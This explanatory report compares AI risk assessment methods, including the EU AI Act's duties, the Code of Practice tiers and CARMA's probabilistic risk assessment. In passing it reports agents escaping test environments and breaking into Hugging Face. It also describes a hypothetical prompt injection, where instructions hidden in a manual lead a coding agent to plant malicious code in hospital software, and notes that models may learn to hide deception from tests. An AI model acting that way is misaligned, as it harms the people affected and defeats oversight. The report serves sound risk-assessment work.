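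The scheme is much less useful for separating a terrorist with a biological tool from a superintelligence that takes over. Chin's answers for the two cases differ on only two of the seven dimensions, intent and entity, even though researchers can examine biological tools today and a superintelligence may never exist. Chin's answers on competency also wouldn't distinguish a clever agent that breaks into one company from a system that could defeat every government.

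Some of the classifications are debatable. Chin classes the reach of biological weapons as internalised, meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, but a pandemic kills people who had nothing to do with the attack. For gradual loss of control, the discussion lists competency and order as variable, while the summary table lists them as competent and first-order. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and assigns no probabilities or severities, so the scheme helps assessors identify risks and choose safeguards, but not estimate how likely or severe the risks are.

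An assessor can combine the two approaches, using the level of the AI to decide what evidence to look for and Chin's questions to work out who could interrupt the harm and where. Some scenarios still won't fit neatly into either scheme. In one of Chin's examples, an AI race leads an authoritarian government to launch an AI-assisted cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. The weapons may be narrow AI, the attacking model general AI, and the race a political matter, so the assessor would have to follow the events in order and estimate each one from its own evidence.

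## The EU AI Act: one assessment for uses, another for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sorts AI systems, so that companies know which duties apply to them. It classifies most systems by what people use them for, and the most capable general-purpose models by what they can do. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to assess the risks of that use, while a company that trains a leading language model has to assess dangers that could arise however its customers use it.

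Both assessments use the same definition of risk. Article 3 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is close to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Under this definition, neither a test score nor a list of possible attackers is enough to assess risk. The definition does not specify an assessment period.

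Severity is also hard to state for some of the harms the Act covers. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that the Act's definition of risk implies numbers, but that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. An assessor can count deaths, but it is much less clear whether ten people rejected for a job by a biased program have suffered more or less than one person wrongly arrested because of another program.

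### A recruitment tool under the rules for high-risk uses

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and lists other uses as *high-risk*. One group of high-risk uses is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is a list of uses in sensitive areas, including recruitment, credit, education, policing and migration. Legislators judged in advance which uses are risky, so a company only has to work out whether its system is on the list. It can claim an exception if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

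Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. A recruiter who receives 400 applications and reads only the top 20 has let the tool reject the other 380. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) names CV review and candidate ranking as typical high-risk uses. It adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, such a use may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

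The firm is the tool's *provider*, and Article 9 requires it to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. The process starts from the tool's *intended purpose*, which is the use the firm describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That purpose might be to rank applicants for office jobs, with a recruiter then reading every application. The firm must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool this way.

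In this invented case, the firm's testers find that the tool selects 20% of applicants with unbroken careers for interviews, but only 12% of equally qualified applicants who took time off to raise children. If 5,000 such parents apply through the tool each year, 400 of them miss out on an interview they would otherwise have had.

The firm must also estimate the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to try. A busy recruiter might automatically reject everyone below a certain score, or a manager might use the rankings to choose whom to dismiss. The firm must assess such uses even if nobody intends harm and its manual advises against them.

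The firm should then apply safeguards in a set order: remove or reduce risks through the tool's design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give customers information and training. If it removes employment dates from the data and retrains the tool, the rate for parents might rise from 12% to 18%, and parents would still lose 100 interviews a year. Article 9 requires the firm to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and to test the tool against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it fixed beforehand. The Act contains no figure for the acceptable gap, so the remaining gap of two percentage points would fail the test if the firm had set a limit of one point and pass if it had set a limit of three.

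Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls *deployers*, also have duties. An employer using the recruitment tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor how it works, and tell applicants and its own workers about it. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council using the recruitment tool would have to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it had ten times as many applicants.

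The council has to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups of people the tool could affect, what could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority. The answers describe exposure well, but the council doesn't explicitly have to give a likelihood, so it could answer every question without estimating how many applicants it will wrongly turn away.

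### When a general-purpose model carries systemic risk

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act's other assessment starts from the model's abilities. The Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the models.

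Measuring such abilities takes time, so the Act includes a shortcut. A general-purpose model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers often estimate this total as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.

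Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power might matter for a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, since it can gain many of the larger model's skills with far less computation. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when better training methods make it out of date.

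The definition's scope also changes as models improve. It refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so, read literally, a model can stop meeting it when its rivals improve, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The fixed compute threshold counteracts this, because the total compute used to train an old model never falls.

Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure. The Code is voluntary. Developers can show compliance by following it, but those that don't must convince the Commission that they have an adequate alternative.

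### Harmful manipulation, step by step

Every developer that follows the Code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation roughly means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The procedure is hard to apply to this risk, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework in 2025. The figures and tiers in this example are invented.

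The developer begins by identifying the risks its model might pose. The Code already lists harmful manipulation, but the developer also has to look for risks that aren't listed. For example, a chatbot might slightly flatter a hundred million users and make each of them a little surer of what they already thought. This may not count as manipulation in the Code's sense, because nobody is pursuing a strategy, so the developer would have to identify the risk itself.

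It then builds scenarios. In one, a foreign group runs thousands of fake accounts during the last six weeks of a national election. The accounts use the model to hold friendly conversations with undecided voters, adapting to what each voter says.

Some evidence comes from outside the model, such as records of earlier influence campaigns and how many people responded to them. The rest comes from tests. The developer might pay 2,000 people to discuss an invented ballot with the model, discuss it with a trained canvasser, or only read a leaflet about it. Suppose the model and the canvassers each change 3 minds in 100, the leaflet changes 1, and only a third of the changes remain a month later. The developer can then estimate that the model lastingly persuades about 1 person in 100, though people in a paid experiment may listen more patiently than strangers online.

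To estimate the risk, the developer has to combine this figure with others that no test of the model can supply. Suppose the accounts reach 1 million of 40 million voters. If 1 in 100 switches from one candidate to the other, 10,000 votes change hands and the margin moves by 20,000 votes, or 0.05 percentage points. If the original margin was equally likely to fall anywhere from ten points one way to ten points the other, the chance that this changes the winner is

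0.05 / 20 = 0.25%

If there is a 20% chance that somebody runs such a campaign, the risk is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 per election. A group that paid people to hold the same conversations might reach only 50,000 voters, which would make the risk 1 in 40,000, so almost all of the risk is uplift from the AI. If the accounts reached 10 million voters, the risk would be 1 in 200.

The developer also compares its model with *risk tiers* that it has already defined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and fixed in advance. They might look like this:

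| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuades no better than a leaflet | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Persuades about as well as a trained canvasser | Limits on bulk accounts and a search for coordinated use |
| 3 | Persuades better than the best canvassers, with effects that last for months | No release until the developer has designed and tested new safeguards |

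The model belongs in tier 2 whether the fake accounts reach one million voters or ten million, although the second case is ten times as risky. A developer that looked only at its tiers would miss this difference, for the same reason that company capability thresholds do not limit risk. The Code reduces the problem by also requiring developers to estimate probability and severity, and by allowing them to build these estimates into their tiers.

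Suppose the limits on bulk accounts cut the campaign's reach from 1 million voters to 100,000, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 20,000 per election. The developer then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for errors such as a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability. As CSET describes the rule, developers should proceed only when all the systemic risks are at acceptable levels. If the risk of manipulation was too high, the developer could not proceed even if the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were acceptable. It could then add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict who can use it, or not release it.

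Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends a report on all of this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must repeat the assessment at least every twelve months. The procedure also includes some forecasting. A template by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code and has a section for estimating when the developer's models will reach higher tiers. A developer that expects to reach tier 3 within eight months has time to prepare, but such an estimate does not give the probability of harm over the next twenty years.

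### Where the two routes meet

Instead of buying a recruitment tool, an employer can paste 300 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then probably have to run the whole Article 9 process on a product it did not build and cannot inspect. The chatbot's developer must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

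Developers have an obvious reason to put such a sentence in their terms. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the guidelines, a limit in the terms of use isn't enough if the product's presentation and marketing promote high-risk uses. A developer whose advertisements show a personnel manager using the product could therefore owe the duties itself.

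Some risks are hard to detect in either assessment. Suppose ten employers use unrelated tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten tools run on one language model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer's assessment would show the same 10% error rate in both cases. The model's developer is better placed to notice the problem, but would have to identify it independently because discrimination is not among the Code's four specified risks.

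Both assessments can miss a dangerous narrow model, such as a biological design tool. The tool may fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but neither lowering the threshold nor having the Commission designate the tool would bring it under the rules on systemic risk, which cover only general-purpose models. The tool is also unlikely to appear among the high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act would cover the tool more easily inside a general-purpose agent, because the agent's developer has to assess the risk of biological weapons under the Code.

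Agents with no fixed purpose pose a different problem. A developer may advertise an agent as an assistant for any office work, and a company that uses it to book flights one day may use it to sort job applications the next. The risk then changes even though the software and its advertising have not, and the employee who made the request may have unknowingly made the company a provider under the Act. Classification by intended purpose works for products that people use roughly as the maker describes, but an agent's maker can truthfully describe its purpose so broadly that it covers almost any use.

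Legislators have tried another test in the bans, effective December 2, 2026, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the law if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A system's ability to produce such material is not an offence on its own. A similar rule for agents would depend on what the agent will foreseeably do and what stops it, which is closer to a risk assessment than a test of the maker's intentions. It would be harder to apply, though, because agents can do far more kinds of harm than image generators can.

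The Act is also unclear about whether it covers unreleased models, such as the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from "development". A developer could therefore cite Article 2 to dispute a duty that the Commission finds in Article 55. In practice, the Commission has treated incidents like the Hugging Face break-in as within its remit.

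### What is in force in December 2026

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties. The Legal 500 gives these dates for the main provisions:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans, such as those on social scoring and manipulative techniques |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; most of the rules on telling people about AI and deepfakes |
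| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual images |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

The high-risk duties don't yet apply to the firm that sells the recruitment tool or to the employers who use it, and some tools may never be covered. A system on the market before December 2027 falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without an Article 9 assessment, as long as it made no significant design changes. Firms with the least-tested tools would then have a reason not to redesign them.

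The rules for general-purpose models do apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. After the agents' break-ins, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was time for the companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with actual incidents.

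So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

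On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which agents had escaped from their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

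In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says the present risks mainly concern cybersecurity and warns of biological weapons in the future. She suspects that some companies' talk of human extinction is marketing, but adds that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

### Too much freedom, or too many duties?

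Critics who want stricter rules object that developers set their own tiers. One company could set its limit for manipulation at a model that persuades as well as an ordinary canvasser, and another at a model that persuades better than any human. A model between those limits would be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second, even though both had followed the Code. CSET replies that developers have to fix their tiers in advance, so they can't loosen them when a finished model turns out to be too dangerous to release.

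That prevents one kind of cheating, but a company can still choose a lax standard at the start. The AI Office is the better safeguard against this, because it receives reports from several developers and can ask the one with the most lenient standard to justify it. It could also publish minimum tiers. But a regulator knows no better than a company what level of persuasion will change an election, and an official tier might stay in force long after the evidence for it was out of date. The case for a public minimum is stronger for deaths, for which other industries already have numerical limits.

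Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they have only given Brussels more time. Ebers (2024), in a working paper on whether the Act is truly risk-based, criticizes the Act for lacking an analysis of benefits, making limited use of empirical evidence and relying on a closed list of categories.

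The Act does address some of this. When the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider the harm that such systems have already caused, whether people can reverse the outcome, and how large and likely the benefits are. Small companies may keep simpler documents. But these provisions concern the list and the paperwork, and Ebers's point about benefits still holds for an individual product. Suppose parents lose 100 interviews a year because of the tool, but would have lost 600 if human recruiters had read the same CVs. A parent looking for work is better off with the tool. Article 9 does not require the firm to compare its tool with the recruiters it replaces, although the firm could cite that comparison when it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

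It is still unclear whether the high-risk duties do enough good to justify their cost, and because of the postponement, there will be little evidence before 2028. Regulators could get some evidence sooner by asking firms that already test their tools to publish the gaps they found and what it cost to close them.

Ebers also questions whether regulating general-purpose models fits a risk-based law, since the risk depends on the use. This is a fair objection to the compute presumption, which applies to a model before anyone has used it. It is weaker against the Code, whose scenarios include attackers, victims and safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had yet chosen a use for the model, so rules that applied only to uses would not have covered it.

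## Probabilistic risk assessment of a whole AI system

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate how likely and how severe systemic risks are, but largely lets them choose the method. Engineers already use *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) for reactors and spacecraft. They trace the ways a whole system could fail, estimate the probability of each step, and combine these estimates into a probability of disaster.

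### From reactors to AI

According to the blog post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, experts recognised in 1966 that a melting core in a large nuclear reactor could break through the barriers around it. American regulators could no longer rely on a simpler safety argument. They had to argue that such an accident was possible but improbable enough, which meant estimating its probability. When work began on the Reactor Safety Study, one technical adviser wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. But because the analysts had written down their assumptions, critics could dispute a particular data source or modelling choice instead of arguing about whether reactors were safe in general.

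A reactor might have two emergency cooling pumps but need only one. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in 1 in 10,000 emergencies. If a flood also disables both pumps in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the figure rises to about 1 in 900. Engineers find such combinations by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes, using a *fault tree*, or forwards from a first failure to everything that might follow, using an *event tree*.

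*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. Unlike a system of pumps and valves, a language model can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. Developers keep changing the model, and an agent can find ways to fail that its developers never listed. The paper compares this to a traditional assessor having to model a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Realistic tests might make up for the missing accident records, but Touzet and colleagues consider such tests intractable.

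Recorded failures may also mislead assessors. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer writing for a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident at once, but a flat spare may stay hidden until the driver needs it. If developers train a model until it passes their tests for deception, they may teach it to conceal deception. The number of recorded failures would then fall even though the system had become no safer.

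### Searching a system for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit project. In their method, assessors start from the system's properties, called *aspects*, and sort them into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning, acting autonomously, using software tools |
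| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Life sciences, software, public security |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Who can use it, which tools it can reach, how fast it runs |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | People's bodies and privacy, institutions, ecosystems |

A test of the model alone would miss differences in affordances, such as whether a coding agent has an administrator's password. The four categories divide into ten groups and about 60 aspects. CARMA supplies sample hazards for them, and assessors have to add others that suit the system.

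Assessors take each aspect in turn as a possible *bottleneck*, holding everything else fixed and imagining that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system. For the coding agent, they might leave its skills alone and imagine it with the widest access any customer might grant, so that it could release software without an engineer's approval. Then they would restore its usual access and imagine that it knew far more about breaking into computers. If only the wider access opens a new route to serious harm, the company should look at access first. Assessors can also leave the AI as it is and imagine a more vulnerable society, such as one where people find it harder to agree on facts.

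Changing one aspect at a time can miss a dangerous combination. An expert hacker without access to a system does little damage, and so does a beginner with access, but an expert with access could do a lot. In an optional second pass, assessors examine pairs of aspects. There are too many groups of three or more to check them all, so for those Wisakanto and colleagues rely on threats that people already know of or can think up.

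For every aspect, assessors also look for harm from both *competence* and *incompetence*, as Chin does. An AI that invents a scam that steals $20 million would cause harm through competence, and one that runs a nuclear plant badly would cause it through incompetence. Some of the worst cases combine the two, because an agent that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule will carry out an unsafe plan efficiently.

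Wisakanto and colleagues expect an AI system's competence to cause larger harms than its incompetence, and they point out that ordinary measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence. That is a good reason to look harder for harms from competence, but the claim about size is a forecast. Incompetence could also cause severe harm, depending largely on what people let the system do. One of their examples at the highest severity level is an AI adviser on geopolitical strategy whose blind spots lead society into catastrophe.

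### Following the harm through society

Assessors next trace a path from the property of the AI to the people, institutions or ecosystems it could harm. They work forwards from the property and backwards from the harm, which helps them notice missing steps. They can also use a list of 26 *propagation operators*, which are ways for a risk to spread, grow or change.

For example, a diagnostic system might be slightly biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up as more people use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same patients get the same wrong answer wherever they go (*correlation* in the list). Medical practice then adapts to the systems (*entrainment*). The result is a public health problem that nobody could see in a single diagnosis.

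Covering diffuse harms like this is an improvement over the cyberattack model of Murray and colleagues, but the estimates are less reliable. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the effect of such societal steps is often too difficult to measure, and that assessors will usually have to rely on structured expert judgement.

### Bands for severity and likelihood

CARMA leaves the assessment period to the assessors, who choose one at the start, "1 year or 5 years" in the paper's example, and use it for every scenario. They also state whether they are assessing one version of a model or a whole product line, including versions that don't exist yet. Results are therefore hard to compare if one covers this year's model for one year and the other covers its successors for five.

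The six-level severity scale covers deaths, financial losses, lost jobs, social disorder, and geopolitical and environmental damage. Deaths and financial losses are the easiest to compare.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
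| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The steps between levels grow from 35-fold between levels 2 and 3 to about 140-fold between levels 5 and 6. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because AI harms can cascade from local incidents to global ones. The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a mistake for $400 billion, since the three levels below it and the one above all come to about $10 million per death. The jobs column has a clearer mistake, because level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, while level 4 starts at 12 million.

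Likelihood comes in bands that each cover a factor of ten. Assessors look up the likelihood and the severity in this table to get a *risk level* from 0 to 9:

| Chance within the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
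| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion have no band.

MIRI explains that refinery engineers use similar bands when they have hundreds of risks to compare. An assessor who can't justify choosing 0.3% over 0.5% may still be able to defend "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". According to the same engineer, a well-run refinery routinely accepts a yearly chance of up to about 1 in 10,000 that a given source of risk kills one person, and NASA accepts up to a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. The refinery's risk would score 1 or 2, and NASA's would score 3. Wisakanto and colleagues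 let the people who use the results decide what level is acceptable.

The paper gives everyday comparisons to help assessors choose a likelihood band, but some are in the wrong band. It puts the chance of rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the real chance is 1 in 46,656, two bands lower. An assessor who matched a scenario to that example could overestimate its likelihood a hundredfold.

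### One hazard, from property to report card

In this example, thousands of software firms use the coding agent, and the assessors have chosen a period of five years. All the figures are invented. A path in CARMA's scheme has six elements:

| Element | In this scenario |
|---|---|
| Property of the system | The agent can use software tools, including the one that releases updates |
| First hazard | It may follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a manual |
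| Intermediate step | It adds malicious code to an update of a hospital scheduling program |
| How the risk spreads | Correlation: hundreds of hospitals install the update on the same night |
| Last hazard before the harm | The hospitals lose their schedules and patient records |
| Where the harm occurs | Patients' bodies, because some die waiting for treatment |

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for the likelihood of a scenario:

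P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

In tests, hired attackers have made the agent add malicious code. This is only partial evidence because a real software firm may have checks that the tests lacked, so the assessors put the first factor at 80%. They put the chance that a criminal uses this ability against a hospital supplier within five years at 10%. If that happens, they estimate a 10% chance of 20 to 699 deaths and a 2% chance of 700 or more.

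The less severe outcome has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%, or 1 in 125, which at severity 2 gives a risk level of 4. The worse outcome has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.16%, or 1 in 625. This is in the same band, but severity 3 raises the risk level to 5. The report card records the highest level in each group of aspects, so the group that contains tool use gets at least a 5. The assessors also mark the scenario as a threat to critical infrastructure and public health, and log their evidence and assumptions, including which safeguards they took to be in place. Using bands keeps the result fairly stable when the inputs are this rough. Doubling both of the last two factors would leave the entry at 5, and halving both would lower it to 4.

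The formula suits misuse better than accidents. When an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a table, nobody has misused it, so the assessors have to replace the middle factor with the chance of the mistake. The formula also works badly for frequent events, because a probability can't exceed 1. A scam that succeeds once in the period and one that succeeds 10,000 times both belong in the top band, unless the assessors define the scenario as the total loss from all such scams. SaferAI's quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks avoids this by counting attempts per year.

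SaferAI also estimates each step of an attack separately instead of using three broad factors. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in which estimates of smaller pieces were better than estimates of the whole. It warns that the studies are old and that combining the smaller estimates may undo the improvement.

### The highest score

The finished report card has a risk level for each of the ten groups, a single maximum for the whole system, and a chart of six kinds of damage to society, such as governance breakdown. It comes with one document showing how many scenarios fall in each cell of the likelihood and severity table, and another giving the reasoning behind each scenario.

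Taking the maximum score prevents a serious risk from being averaged away, but it ignores the number of risks. If a system has 40 independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of killing 40,000 people, every scenario scores 6, and so does the system. The chance that at least one happens is 18%, which would score 8. To see this higher risk, a reader would have to notice the 40 scenarios in the other document.

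Using the maximum can also overstate the risk. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. The highest of five honest estimates is usually above the true value, and the highest of ten is usually higher still, so a company could raise its own score just by adding assessors.

One scenario may determine the total for any very capable system. An assessor who sees more than a 1-in-100-million chance that the system kills 500 million people has to enter at least a 6. MIRI's engineer uses a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction, the median from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which would score 9. Even if that estimate is 10,000 times too high, the score is 7. But the survey estimate covers the whole field of AI, not one system over five years, and the engineer thinks traditional methods "mostly fail" for the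 long-term effects of AI smarter than people. Readers who disagree about extinction will learn more from the ten separate levels than from the maximum.

### Breadth or depth

Wisakanto and colleagues admit that assessors rarely have time both to cover every danger and to study each one closely. Their paper chooses breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that this breadth leaves assessors with a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios.

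The numbers support that objection. Sixty aspects, each with one scenario for competence and one for incompetence, make 120 scenarios. The aspects also form 1,770 pairs, which would take a single assessor most of a working year at an hour per pair. CARMA therefore offers eleven versions of the procedure, and the quicker ones examine only the ten groups of aspects, which form 45 pairs. However, an assessor who spends an hour on "reasoning" as a whole will probably miss things they would have found by spending an hour each on planning and moral judgement.

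SaferAI had the same problem, since it had to cut 560 possible scenarios to nine. This selection was also a broad, rough assessment, but without a score for each scenario. Every assessor has to make such a selection, and others can criticise it more easily if the assessor logs the reasons for each choice.

A broad scan is most useful when a few hazards account for nearly all the risk and nobody knows which ones. If one hazard in 100 is a thousand times worse than the rest, a detailed study of nine chosen at random has a 9% chance of including it, while a rough scan of all 100 should find it even if every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. When experts already know which two or three hazards dominate, the scan mostly wastes their time. New general-purpose agents seem closer to the first case. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios resembled the Hugging Face breach, whereas CARMA's list includes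 autonomy, access control and the system's own cybersecurity. Assessors who worked through that list would have had to consider an agent that left its test environment, though they might still have rated it very unlikely.

Rough estimates are less useful for choosing safeguards. A filter that cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 125 to 1 in 900 would prevent six out of seven attacks but leave the risk level unchanged, because both figures are in the same band. A much weaker filter could lower the level by cutting the chance from 1 in 990 to 1 in 1,010. To decide whether a filter is worth its price, a company needs a more precise estimate for the specific scenario the filter is meant to prevent.

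*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the PRA for AI project's website, warns that the list's ready-made categories and examples may anchor assessors and narrow what they think of. It adds that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise, and may be out of date soon after it is finished.

### No published assessment yet

CARMA turned the procedure into a spreadsheet workbook and released an early test version in November 2024. Wisakanto and colleagues planned to publish case studies. A year after the release, the PRA for AI project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still listed no completed assessment of a real AI system, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere.

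Experts from other high-risk fields reviewed the framework and liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and makes assessors write down their uncertainty. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Their feedback is encouraging about the design but doesn't show that the scores are right. Wisakanto and colleagues compared PRA with eight other kinds of assessment, such as safety benchmarks and audits, and gave it the top rating on seven of nine criteria, including how well a method's results reflect actual safety. They rated it low on objectivity. Without a completed assessment, the high ratings are predictions by the method's designers.

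CARMA could check whether different people get the same answer, even though nobody can yet check an estimate such as a 1-in-625 chance of a hospital disaster. Two teams could separately assess one model, using the same information and period. If one gave tool use a 3 and the other a 7, users would know not to rely on small differences between report cards.

### Looking for unsafe interactions instead

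System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies in 2023, does not need probabilities. Engineers already use it for aircraft, cars and railways. It starts from the idea that accidents happen when controls are inadequate, even if no part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, illustrated here with a railway level crossing, an example that is not from the paper.

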